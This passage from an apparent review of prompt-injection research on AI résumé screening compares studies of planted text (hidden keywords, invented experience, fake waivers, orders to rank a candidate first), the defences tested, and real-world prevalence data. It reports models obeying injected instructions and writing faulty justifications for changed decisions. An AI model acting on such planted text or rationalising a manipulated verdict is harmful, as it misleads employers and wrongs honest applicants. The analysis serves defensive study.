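Fleiss' kappa measures how far such agreement exceeds chance:

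κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement between two annotators, averaged over all pairs, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. All three annotators agreed on 25 of the 61 items. They split two against one on the other 36, so only one of the three pairs agreed on each of those. P is therefore (25 + 36/3)/61, or 61%. Pₑ is about 53%, so kappa is 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With three grades instead of two, kappa falls to 0.12.

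Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 20% of the 463 pairs as potential or strong matches, compared with 80% for the distilled DeepSeek model. An employer that switched from one model to the other would change far more decisions than most of the attacks did.

Because of this, the 19 pairs that all three annotators rejected are more informative than the overall rates. The models graded 5.3% of these pairs as potential or strong matches without an attack, and an average of 42.2% with planted text. This is the study's best evidence that planted text can promote clearly unsuitable candidates, not just borderline ones whom another recruiter might have accepted anyway.

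The sample is very small, though, and the baseline looks odd. Mu and colleagues describe 5.3% as an average over their models, but it is exactly one candidate in 19, and one of the models accepts 80% of candidates overall. If the baseline came from a single strict model and the 42.2% from all of them, part of the increase comes from changing models. The two GPT-5 configurations at minimal effort also raise the average. If those two upgraded about 93% of these candidates, as they did overall, the other ten configurations averaged about 32%.

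### One sentence among ten résumés

Baxi and colleagues tested shorter text in a ranking, where candidates compete directly. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 each ranked ten invented résumés for an IT support job and briefly justified each rank. One résumé contained an extra sentence near the top or bottom. The sentence was either a description of the candidate as exceptionally well qualified or an instruction to rate her above everyone else whatever the résumé contained. The researchers ran 100 rounds for each condition and shuffled the résumés every time.

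Every candidate in the equal pool had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the mixed pool, five candidates had five years and five had ten. The table shows the mean rank gain of a single injector, with the share of the largest possible gain in brackets. For the mixed pool, the largest possible gain is based on the assumption that, without the injection, the model would rank the five more experienced candidates highest.

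| Candidate | Largest possible gain | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, order | GPT-4o mini, praise | GPT-4o mini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.5 | 4.16 (92%) | 4.09 (91%) | 0.64 (14%) | 2.36 (53%) |
| Mixed pool, stronger | 2 | 1.46 (73%) | 1.96 (98%) | 0.11 (6%) | 1.03 (51%) |
| Mixed pool, weaker | 7 | 3.04 (43%) | 6.50 (93%) | −0.04 (none) | 2.64 (38%) |

With the order in place, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved nearly every candidate to or near the top, and having five years less experience made little difference. Baxi and colleagues report that injection is "less effective on average" in mixed pools. This holds for praise on both models and for the order on GPT-4o mini, but not for the order on DeepSeek-V3.2, where the gains for stronger and weaker candidates average 4.23 places, slightly more than the 4.09 in the equal pool.

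A sentence of praise usually did nothing for less experienced candidates, but when it worked, it moved them past all or nearly all of the more experienced ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the less experienced candidates rose in only 41% of rounds, yet their average gain over all rounds was 3.04 places. In the rounds where they rose, they must have gained at least 3.04/0.41 = 7.4 places on average.

Success rates in a ranking can mislead if the order of equal candidates is partly random. If a model randomly reshuffled ten equal candidates each time, a résumé with no added text would rise in 45% of repeats. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rates of 85% and 86% in the equal pool are well above that. GPT-4o mini's rate for praise was only 7.4%, so it must have kept nearly the same order from one ranking to the next. The few résumés that did rise gained at least 8.6 places out of a possible nine, which the paper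 does not explain. Mean rank gain is a safer measure because random rises and falls cancel out.

Baxi and colleagues did not test a neutral sentence either. Their résumés share a template, so any addition makes a résumé stand out. In the equal pool, DeepSeek-V3.2 responded as strongly to praise as to the order, and a neutral sentence might have produced some of the same gain. In the mixed pool, the order worked much better than praise, so the content of the sentence clearly mattered there.

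The researchers also let several candidates in the same experience group inject text. The gains from praise fell rapidly towards zero as more of the weaker candidates used it. A shortage of places can't explain a fall that large. If all five weaker candidates inject text and the model obeys, they move from places 6–10 to places 1–5, an average gain of five places, compared with seven for a single injector. The models must therefore have responded less to praise when many résumés contained it. Orders gave larger gains, which also shrank as more candidates used them.

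The design is clean but narrow, with one job and years of experience as the only measure of quality. The sample résumé in the paper belongs to a software engineer and contains little about IT support. With real applicants, differences in skills and past jobs would make the model more likely to ignore a sentence of praise, but might or might not make it more likely to ignore an instruction.

### False approvals and lower standards

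Roy and colleagues planted text that imitated how a company makes exceptions. One version claimed that a manager had already chosen the candidate and asked the model to mark every requirement as met. Another claimed that any missing qualification had been officially waived. The third described the review as preliminary and told the model to accept related experience as proof of the required experience, without asking for a particular decision.

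The researchers placed the text at the top, middle or end of the résumé and tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The system message told each model to shortlist only candidates whose résumés showed every required qualification, and a separate user message contained the résumé. Three of the four models still often followed the planted text, so putting the résumé in a separate message was not enough to prevent the attack.

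They then presented the same résumés in four other ways, all of which included a warning to treat the résumé as evidence and never as instructions. One used the warning alone, one added marks at the start and end of the résumé, one replaced the spaces in it with a special character, and one encoded the whole text, which the model had to decode first. According to Roy and colleagues, setting the résumé apart in the prompt can reduce compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but not in every model. Replacing the spaces greatly reduced compliance in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to comply. On GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone stopped every attack they tried.

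When given only the hiring rule, the same four models complied with 65% of requests from an unauthorised user to drop a requirement and shortlist the candidate. Applicants' planted text may therefore be at least as effective as an insider's open request, though the wording differed and the insider test used a separate set of 56 résumés.

Roy and colleagues also checked the models' reasons. They compared 2,191 pairs of answers, one with and one without an unauthorised request from a user or a résumé, in cases where the original decision went against the attacker. The decision changed in 93 pairs, or 4%, far below 96%, which shows how much a success rate depends on the requests and protections tested. All 93 changed decisions came with a new fault in the justification, such as a missing qualification that the model now marked as met, compared with only 8 of the 2,098 unchanged decisions. A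 recruiter who reads the model's reasons but not the résumé may therefore see a coherent case for the wrong candidate.

### Newer commercial models

The most careful test of recent commercial models used academic papers instead of résumés. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers on a ten-point scale, in about 40,000 trials. The models graded each paper both without planted text and with a planted order to award full marks, which was either one sentence or a long paragraph. The researchers repeated every combination ten times, which largely averages out random variation. They too did not test neutral planted text.

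Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely changed their scores in response to injected instructions. Gemini 3 Pro raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points when a long instruction was placed at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. GPT-4o mini raised its scores by nearly 20 points on average. Across the three newer model families combined, the increase was about 2.6 points.

In tests by Wanjura and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted prompt injection even with its reasoning switched off. In the test by Mu and colleagues, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort upgraded 83% of candidates after a single injected line. OpenAI may have made the later model more resistant, or a detailed marking scheme may be harder to manipulate than a three-way grade. Much of the 83% may also have had causes other than the model following the injected instruction. Running both models on the same résumés,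 with neutral text as a control, would help distinguish these explanations.

Models that resist planted text rarely flag it. The newer models flagged an injection in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. An employer therefore can't assume that applicants' files are clean just because the screening model hasn't flagged anything.

A general prompt-injection benchmark provides figures for models released in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol for an attacker with fifteen attempts. With a single attempt, the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1%, which is the closer comparison for an applicant who can apply only once. But the benchmark did not use résumés, and a model that ignores planted commands may still treat an invented job as real.

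No published résumé experiment appears to cover Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 or the leading commercial models that followed them. The newest models in the hiring studies are the four that Roy and colleagues tested, all of which anyone can download. Their results provide little evidence about screeners whose vendors rent a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

### Why the results differ

GPT-4o mini appears in three of the studies, which makes it the best case for comparison.

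| Study | Planted text | Result on GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baxi and colleagues | One sentence of praise | 7.4% rose in the ranking |
| Mu and colleagues | One line stating a strong match | 12.6% rose by a grade |
| Baxi and colleagues | One-sentence order | 59.7% rose in the ranking |
| Mu and colleagues | Easier requirements with several orders | 97.5% rose by a grade |
| Wanjura and colleagues | Orders of a sentence or a paragraph | Marks rose by nearly 20 points on average |

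Instruction injection worked 13% of the time in one study and 60% in another, but the results mostly agree when the injections are grouped by their wording instead of the researchers' labels. Statements that the candidate is good had little effect on this model, while orders had a large one. Length and repetition probably helped as well, since Wanjura and colleagues found the long order up to six times as effective as the short one on GPT-4o mini.

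The same attack can look weak or overwhelming depending on how a test measures success. Suppose planted text adds six points to a hidden score from 0 to 100, and the model gives one of three grades, with boundaries at 50 and 80. If candidates' scores are evenly spread, the text raises the grade of only those within six points below a boundary, so the success rate is 12%. If the test instead ranks ten candidates with almost identical scores, the same six points would put the attacker first every time.

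The best position for the injected text seems to depend on the model, so the evidence on position is also less contradictory than it seems. Mu and colleagues conclude that the end of the résumé is consistently the most effective position, but it was the most effective in only four of their twelve configurations, while fields such as the name were the most effective in six. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable at the end of the document, both in their test and in the one by Wanjura and colleagues. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to text at the beginning of the "About" section more than twice as often as to text at the end of the résumé, and Gemini 3 Pro did not respond at all to text at the end of a paper.

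Most of these experiments focus on injected orders and praise, but Zhang and colleagues found that over 90% of the injected text in real résumés was data without any instruction. Only Mu and colleagues tested that kind directly. Excluding the two GPT-5 configurations at minimal effort, the attacks' success rates were 7% to 23% for hidden keywords and 17% to 46% for invented experience. The keyword rates are low enough that random variation between runs could explain much of them.

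## Experiments with defences and their cost to honest applicants

An employer can defend against planted text when the parser extracts the résumé or when the software assembles the prompt, and a developer can do so earlier by training the model to resist it. Any of these defences can also change the results of applicants who planted nothing, so a test has to report both how many attacks still succeed and how many honest applicants lose their place.

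### Four defences applied to one line

Suppose the back-end engineer's résumé contains a line of white text stating that the employer has waived the testing requirement.

One defence is to keep only the text that a reader would see. Barach's program ResumeShield does this for résumés in web-page format. It discards everything a browser wouldn't display, including white text, comments and metadata. It then deletes invisible characters and replaces letters from other alphabets that imitate Latin ones. Because the filtering ignores what the text means, it removes a hidden list of skills just as well as a hidden instruction, but it doesn't stop attacks in visible text. The published version doesn't cover PDF or Word files, in which text can sit behind an image or outside the edge of the page.

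A warning leaves the line in the prompt and adds an instruction about it. Mu and colleagues' one-sentence warning told the model to grade anyone trying to cheat as no match. Roy and colleagues' warning only told the model to treat the résumé as evidence. If the first warning works, the model rejects the engineer, but if the second works, it grades her on her real qualifications.

Mu and colleagues changed the model itself by training it on 10,000 examples from a general collection of conversations, each with a task and a text to work on. They inserted an unrelated instruction from another example between two sentences of each text and trained the model to point it out instead of following it. The inserted instructions were harmless, such as a request to list smartphone features, so the model had to learn to recognise misplaced instructions rather than malicious ones. The researchers used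 no résumés in the training and relied on the model applying what it had learned to hiring.

When the software assembles the prompt, it can also put a marker before and after the résumé and state, in the employer's part of the prompt, that everything between the markers is data. It deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so that the engineer can't end the marked region early and continue as if she were the employer. The white line still reaches the model, but inside the marked region. In ResumeShield, the markers and the statement add only about 55 tokens to each prompt.

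### What a warning and training achieved

Mu and colleagues tested the warning and the training separately and together. The table shows, as percentages, attack success rates averaged over the four positions in the résumé and the share of unattacked applicants whom the model graded as potential or strong matches.

| Defence | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | Altered job requirements | Unattacked applicants accepted |
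|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 16.3 | 41.1 | 80.9 | 46.2 |
| Warning | 18.8 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 80.7 | 33.7 |
| Training | 16.0 | 12.3 | 24.5 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
| Both | 9.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 41.1 | 26.8 |

The warning roughly halved the success of keywords and invented experience but made almost no difference to altered job requirements, probably because the planted requirements look like an update from the employer rather than a candidate's attempt to cheat. Training helped more because it teaches the model to detect any instruction that doesn't belong in the text. With both defences, altered requirements still worked on 41.1% of candidates.

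The benefit of training also depended on the position of the attacker's text, which an applicant is free to choose. Training cut the average attack success rate from 52.1% to 20.1% when the text was at the end of the résumé, but only from 38.7% to 30.9% when it was at the beginning of the "About" section.

These results probably come from one model, Qwen3 8B without reasoning. Its acceptance rate in the study's comparison of 463 pairs was also 46.2%, and all four acceptance rates in the table correspond to whole numbers of those pairs (214, 156, 166 and 124). The warning worked much better on some other models, lowering the success rate of altered requirements from 97.5% to 44.2% on GPT-4o mini and from 50.8% to 20.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average across the study's twelve configurations fell from 67% to 50%. Because the effect varies this much, an employer has to test a warning on the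 model it uses.

### Fewer acceptances among honest applicants

Mu and colleagues describe the fall in acceptances as an increase in false rejections of 12.5 percentage points for the warning, 10.4 for training and 19.4 for both. They subtract these figures from 100 to get "utility scores" of 87.5%, 89.6% and 80.6%. These scores make the losses look smaller than they are, because most applicants in the sample had failed without any defence and so had no acceptance to lose. Of the 214 who had passed, at least 58 (27%) lost their place with the warning, at least 22% with training and at least 42% with both.

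None of these applicants had planted text, so there were no attacks to detect. The model may have misclassified some honest résumés as attacks, but it may also have applied a stricter standard to everyone, as if the employer had raised the cutoff. A prompt that mentions cheating could easily make a model less likely to accept borderline candidates.

A shifted threshold can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a model passes everyone with a hidden score of at least 50, and planted text adds six points. An applicant with 45 points then passes with 51. If a warning raises the model's threshold to 56, she fails. The planted text still adds six points, but a tester who compares her result with the grades given before the warning would record a blocked attack. An honest applicant with 53 points, who would have passed before the warning, now fails too.

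The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing each attacked résumé with its unattacked version under the same defence. The formula in the paper by Mu and colleagues refers only to a "baseline rating", so it is unclear whether the defence was active for the baseline. The tester can also lower the cutoff until the defended model again accepts 46.2% of unattacked applicants, and then count the successful attacks. This requires a numerical score, because three grades are too coarse for a small adjustment. Mu and colleagues advise employers to recalibrate their thresholds after adding a defence.

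The training may have lowered acceptances in another way. In the example the paper prints, the trained model points out the injected instruction and asks the user to clarify instead of finishing its task. The screening prompt allows only a grade as an answer. If the model sometimes questioned honest résumés in this way and the software counted each response as no match, the acceptance rate would fall even though the model had not judged those applicants unsuitable.

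Some of the lost acceptances may have been correct rejections. The study counts applicants as legitimate if their résumés weren't used in an attack, whether or not they were qualified. In a separate sample of 61 pairs, the three human annotators unanimously accepted only six. A model that accepts 46% of applicants probably accepts some whom a recruiter would reject, and a stricter model may reject them along with suitable applicants. The annotators disagreed too often for the study to separate the two groups.

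### A perfect score from a simulated screener

Barach tested ResumeShield on 104 synthetic documents. He left 32 clean and planted instructions in the other 72, delivered in nine ways. Half the instructions used well-known wording, and the other half expressed the same intent in words chosen to get past ResumeShield's list of suspicious phrases. An attack counted as a success if the screener followed the instruction, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moved the candidate up to the best verdict.

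| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Removing suspicious phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing hidden text | 33.3% |
| All filters, including character clean-up | 16.7% |
| Marking candidate text as data, no filters | 0% |
| Filters and marking | 0% |

The 16.7% that got past all the filters amounts to 12 of the 72 documents. Barach attributes these successes to the reworded instructions. That number would fit four reworded instructions in plain view, four broken up by invisible characters and four written with lookalike letters. In the last two cases, cleaning up the characters would turn the instruction into ordinary text, but its wording would still not match the phrase list.

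The attack success rates were zero because the screener was a short program that Barach wrote for the benchmark, not a language model. The program follows any instruction it recognises outside the marked region and ignores all instructions inside it, so no attack could succeed once the software put the whole résumé between the markers. The result shows that the design is logically sound if the model ignores instructions between the markers, but not how often a real model would do so. Barach acknowledges this limitation and expects some attacks to succeed on production models.

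He nevertheless argues that marking will remain more effective than filtering. That also depends on the model. If a real model followed a quarter of the instructions inside the markers, marking alone would leave 25% of attacks effective, compared with 16.7% for the filters. Roy and colleagues, who used real models, found that setting the résumé apart worked very well on some and poorly on others. Marking is still worth adopting because it has almost no drawbacks, but an employer can't assume that it makes filters unnecessary.

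#### The concealment dilemma

ResumeShield also has a detector that flags suspicious files separately from the cleaning. It found 68 of the 72 attacks. The four it missed were all reworded instructions in visible text. Hiding these instructions would have triggered the detector regardless of their wording, because résumés rarely contain invisible text.

An attacker can evade a phrase list by rewording the injected instruction, but can evade a search for hidden text only by leaving the instruction visible, where a recruiter may read it. Barach calls this the concealment dilemma.

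Applicants do face this dilemma, but only if the detector catches every way of hiding text and somebody opens the file. This detector doesn't yet handle PDFs, and where software rejects or advances applicants with no human check, a visible instruction is no riskier than a hidden one. Applicants can also avoid the dilemma by switching to visible praise or false claims of experience, which don't incriminate anyone at a glance.

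Phrase lists also perform poorly on real résumés. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) compare a detector for the job site Indeed with a list of 35 banned phrases. The list caught 37% of the injections in a set of real résumés. It caught only 0.2% in a synthetic set, where the researchers had disguised most of the injections by encoding the text or inserting extra characters.

### Models trained to keep instructions and data apart

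Marking would work better if the model had learned what the markers mean. *StruQ* (2024) provides this training. Its software sends the developer's prompt and the outside data to the model as separate parts, called a structured query, and the model learns to follow instructions only in the prompt. *StruQ* reports good protection against attacks written by people, but *SecAlign* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, notes that an attack with computer-optimised wording succeeded against *StruQ*'s defence more than half the time.

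*SecAlign* adds a comparison between a good and a bad answer. The developer puts an unrelated instruction into the data and prepares one response that carries out the real task and one that obeys the planted instruction. Training then makes the first more likely and the second less likely by minimising

L = −ln σ(β [ln(p(good)/p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the loss. At the start, p equals p₀, the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the good answer and halved that of the bad one, the bracket is ln 4, so σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

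The paper reports that no attack made without computer optimisation succeeded against the trained models. The strongest attack tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 8% of the time.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, then found that this protection could make a model worse at ordinary work. They applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and gave it office tasks that required it to use other software. With no attack present, the share it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The original training had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In these tasks, that was often the user's real request. A screening model trained the same way could ignore an employer's question if it came after the résumé.

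Chen and colleagues corrected this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and taking the example answers from the model itself instead of an older one. Performance on eight ordinary benchmarks then fell by at most 2.7 percentage points compared with the untrained model. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 95.7% to 0.5% on one benchmark and from 99.7% to 4.0% on another. The training may also help with honest documents that contain orders, such as a technical writer's sample instructions. When asked to reword such sentences, the trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

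Defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. One adaptive attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the improved 70-billion-parameter model.

In the same study, the commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted nearly all attacks on tasks in which a model acts through other software. On one benchmark of such tasks, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On a benchmark that tests whether a model keeps instructions and data apart in ordinary text, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. Reading a résumé is closer to the second kind of task, so a vendor's good results for software agents may be a poor guide to how well its screening product resists attacks.

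Neither *SecAlign* nor its successor was tested on hiring, and both address planted instructions only, not invented experience.

### When software flags a résumé

A detector's value depends on how rare attacks are. Augey and colleagues tested their detector on 1,945 real résumés, including 168 that human reviewers had confirmed as attacks. In their system, a small language model checks every file and passes suspicious ones to a larger model. The best version found 165 of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the 1,777 harmless files, a false-alarm rate of 0.17%.

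Among a million résumés, that rate would produce about 1,700 false alarms. The researchers estimate that at least 0.01% of the résumés Indeed receives contain injections. At 0.01%, a million résumés would contain 100 attacks, and the detector would find about 98 of them, so only one flag in 18 would be correct. If 1% of résumés contained attacks, as Zhang and colleagues found when they also counted hidden data, about 85% of the flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on three files. The harmless résumés also came from a stream that Indeed was searching for attacks, so they may look more suspicious than average.

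ResumeShield's detector raised no false alarms on its 32 clean documents. In a sample that small, even a detector that wrongly flags 9% of clean files would have about a 5% chance of raising none.

#### Innocent causes

A flag can be correct even when the applicant did not intend to cheat. Templates and file converters can leave invisible text in a résumé, and so can scanning, which often adds a layer of recognised text under the image to make the page searchable. Some of the invisible characters that ResumeShield looks for are part of normal spelling in Persian, and others control the direction of mixed Arabic and English text. Barach warns that false alarms are unlikely to affect all applicants equally, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant has.

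Augey and colleagues found that even a large model missed a three-word appeal to be hired. They point out that such a line could be a sincere plea or an instruction to the software.

#### Reject, clean or review

Rejecting every flagged applicant takes the least effort and is the strongest deterrent, but honest applicants flagged by mistake are rejected too, usually without learning why. The warning that Mu and colleagues tested is a hidden form of this policy. It tells the model to reject anyone it suspects and to return only a grade, so the employer has no record of which rejections were based on suspicion.

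Cleaning the file avoids accusing the applicant. The software deletes text that a reader would not see and scores the rest, so an applicant with a faulty template is still considered, and an attacker gets only the score that the visible résumé merits. However, an attacker whose attempt fails loses nothing. Cleaning can also damage honest files. A program that drops all invisible text would remove the machine-readable text from a scanned résumé, and one that converts lookalike letters could garble a name in Cyrillic. A filter that deletes listed phrases might remove relevant lines from the résumé of a security specialist who describes her work on prompt injection.

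Having a person review a flagged file takes time, but not much for a single vacancy. With 200 applicants and a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, an employer would review an innocent file about once in every three vacancies. The reviewer can compare the original page with the extracted text and ask the applicant for a plain copy. However, the flag may prejudice the reviewer against a qualified applicant because of how her file is formatted.

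Barach recommends cleaning and marking every résumé and sending flagged ones to a reviewer with the evidence attached. This is the best available combination because the protection doesn't depend on the detector being right, and nobody loses an interview because of a false alarm alone. Mu and colleagues add that the employer should keep both the original file and the cleaned text, since a reviewer would need both to check what the software removed.

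#### What employment lawyers advise

The legal advice is similar. *AI Prompt Injections*, from the US law firm Mintz, recommends tools that flag invisible text and calls meaningful human review the "single most important safeguard". It also tells employers to ask vendors how they detect planted text, to test screening tools regularly, and to keep records in case an applicant challenges a decision. The firm's podcast, *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, adds that recruiters should check credentials and hold interviews in person. These steps can also expose false claims made in visible text.

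Human review protects honest applicants only if it includes the people whom the software rejected. A recruiter who opens only the shortlist may notice an unqualified candidate whom planted text promoted, but will never see a qualified one whom a stricter model removed. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) advises employers not to let AI reject applicants on its own. For an employer with thousands of applications, that rule would undo much of the saving from automation. It would take less work for a recruiter to read a random sample of the rejected résumés after each change to the defences.

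## Hidden text in real applications and outside tests of hiring tools

Laboratory experiments can show that hidden text changes a model's answer, but not how many applicants use it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés for text that a parser extracts but a reader can't see. hireEZ supplied the résumés after removing names, contact details and personal links. The paper, written for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, is the first large-scale study of the practice.

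The résumés form two datasets. One has 83,277 résumés from a hireEZ product that matches applicants with jobs, and covers July 2024 to November 2025. The other has 113,405 from several companies' applicant tracking systems and goes back to July 2019.

### Two ways to find text that nobody can see

The researchers built two detectors, both of which use OpenAI's GPT-5. The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, starts with simple rules. It measures the font size of each piece of text in the PDF, how much ink the text leaves on the page, and how far it stands out from the background. For colour, it calculates the distance

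D = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

where r, g and b are the levels of red, green and blue, from 0 to 255, in the text and the background. Black text on a white page has a distance of 442. Text with all three levels at 250 has a distance of only 8.7 from white, and the detector marks it as suspicious. About 2% of résumés trip one of the rules. GPT-5 then receives only the suspicious passages and decides whether each one is an attempt to influence the software or an accident.

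The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns each page into an image, extracts the text separately, and asks GPT-5 which extracted words are missing from the image. Because it has no rules about fonts or colours, it can catch a hiding method that no rule anticipates. On long résumés, however, GPT-5 sometimes reports that visible text is hidden.

The first detector takes 1.35 seconds to check a résumé and costs a hundredth of a cent. The second takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. Checking the whole collection costs roughly $20 with the first and $2,680 with the second. The researchers used the cheaper detector for their main count.

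Before that, they ran both detectors on the first dataset and got results from both for 62,029 résumés. Most of the others were too long for the second detector to finish in time. They then checked a sample by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
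| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rule-based detector flagged 793 résumés. If all 517 joint flags were correct and 60% of the other 276 were, about 683 flags were correct, which gives a precision of 86.1%. The same calculation gives 92.7% for the image-based detector, but it missed more of the confirmed cases.

A flag counted as correct if the text was in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence the software. The last condition is a judgement about intent, and nobody asked the applicants what they intended. The paper calls the files "malicious", although Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke University, reports that the researchers do not assume bad intent, because some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text.

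### About one résumé in a hundred

The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 résumés (1.03%), with a rate of 1.19% in the first dataset and 0.91% in the second. These figures are not corrected for false alarms. If 86.1% of the flags were correct in both datasets, about 1,750 résumés (0.9%) contained deliberate hidden text. The precision could differ in the second dataset, where the files are older and more varied and the researchers did no comparable hand check.

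Zhang and colleagues describe 1% as a conservative lower bound because any detector misses some cases, but that holds only if the detector missed at least as many real cases as it wrongly flagged. It wrongly flagged about 110 of the 62,029 résumés and missed 41 cases that the other detector caught. For the errors to balance, it would also have to have missed about 70 cases among the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged, or roughly one in 900. A hand check of 100 files can't rule that out, so the true rate could be slightly above or below 1%.

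#### Mostly skills, and few orders

A language model sorted the hidden passages by type. Data injection without any instructions accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the first dataset and 95.7% in the second. Lists of skills were the most common type. Others included invented work experience, certificates, and requirements copied word for word from a job advert.

About 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or one in 1,400, therefore contained an order to the software. The rate was roughly one in 900 in the newer dataset and one in 2,500 in the older one. The team that built Indeed's detector put the rate at Indeed at 0.01% or more, which is consistent with both figures.

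The 1% thus mostly measures hidden keyword stuffing, which is older than language-model screening. The researchers found hidden skills in résumés from 2019, when the likely targets were keyword searches and simple matching software. By the time Schneier (2023) commented on press reports of the trick in *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, applicants were pasting whole job descriptions into their files in white text. He doubted that it would get many people a job, since an employer would eventually notice the missing skills.

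News reports have tended to omit the distinction. Kingery describes the whole 1% as résumés with concealed instructions, and Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) repeats this description, which is wrong for more than nine in ten of the flagged résumés.

About 60% of the résumés with instructions to the model combined several techniques, for example by telling the model to forget its task and then supplying the verdict. Another 28% contained only a request to be hired. Zhang and colleagues found no machine-optimised attacks, in which a computer searches for the string of characters that most changes a particular model's output. Such a search usually requires access to the model, or at least many answers from it, and applicants have neither. The detector may also have missed such attacks, because optimised strings often look like gibberish,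 and a language model asked to separate manipulation from accidents could easily mistake them for file-conversion errors.

#### A rise in 2024, then a fall

According to the paper's abstract, hidden injections have become noticeably more common "over the past one to two years". In the longer dataset, however, the rate rose in 2024 and then fell. The detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in each half-year from late 2019 to late 2023, about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer dataset, the rate fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

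Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 1.2% to 0.67%. If the 13 half-years contributed equally to the longer dataset, each contains about 8,700 résumés, and those rates correspond to about 105 and 58 files. A change in the mix of employers could still explain some of the fall. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they had no data to test either idea.

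Kingery reports that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This probably refers to the estimated number of affected résumés on hireEZ's platform, which the researchers calculated by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés received. Since the rate fell by about a third, a sevenfold increase would mean that the total grew roughly tenfold (7 × 1.5/1.0 = 10.5). All of the growth would then come from hireEZ handling more résumés. Reviewers would have more flagged files to check, but this doesn't mean that applicants became more likely to hide text. Journal de l'Économie's *CV piégés*, a French business article, reported the figure as a 700% rise in prevalence.

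#### A comparison that favours the new detectors

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged over 90% of all the files. Only 0.9% of its flags were correct, slightly below the 1% expected from picking files at random.

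But all 100 positive cases were résumés that both new detectors had already flagged, so each detector was certain to find all of them. The 100 could not include a résumé that only a general detector could catch, such as one with a visible instruction. If such a résumé was among the other 9,900, the test would have counted flagging it as a false positive.

The general detectors also look mainly for instructions, and if the 100 résumés were typical, only nine or ten contained one. The seven résumés PromptArmor flagged could therefore be most of what it was built to find. The comparison does show that such tools miss hidden lists of skills, which look like ordinary résumé content once a program has extracted them. Ranking the detectors fairly would require résumés labelled without using any of them.

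#### Who hides text, and whether it works

Hidden text turned up at similar rates in every large group of applicants. Technology and media workers accounted for the most cases, but their rates, 1.26% and 1.04% in the two datasets, were close to average. People with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than those with bachelor's degrees. The rate for people with doctorates was about half the average, but that figure is based on seven résumés in one dataset and five in the other. Arts and design had one of the highest rates, also based on a small number of files. Some of those may be false alarms, because the manual check found that decorative text in the same colour as the page could trigger the rules.

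The study has no evidence on whether any of this text helped. The résumés came without a record of who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to try attacks on hireEZ's live systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants. One of the researchers, Neil Gong of Duke University, told Kingery that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study did not measure this. Nor does the study show weaker candidates overtaking stronger ones, although Journal de l’Économie states that it does.

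### Why other counts range from 1% to 41%

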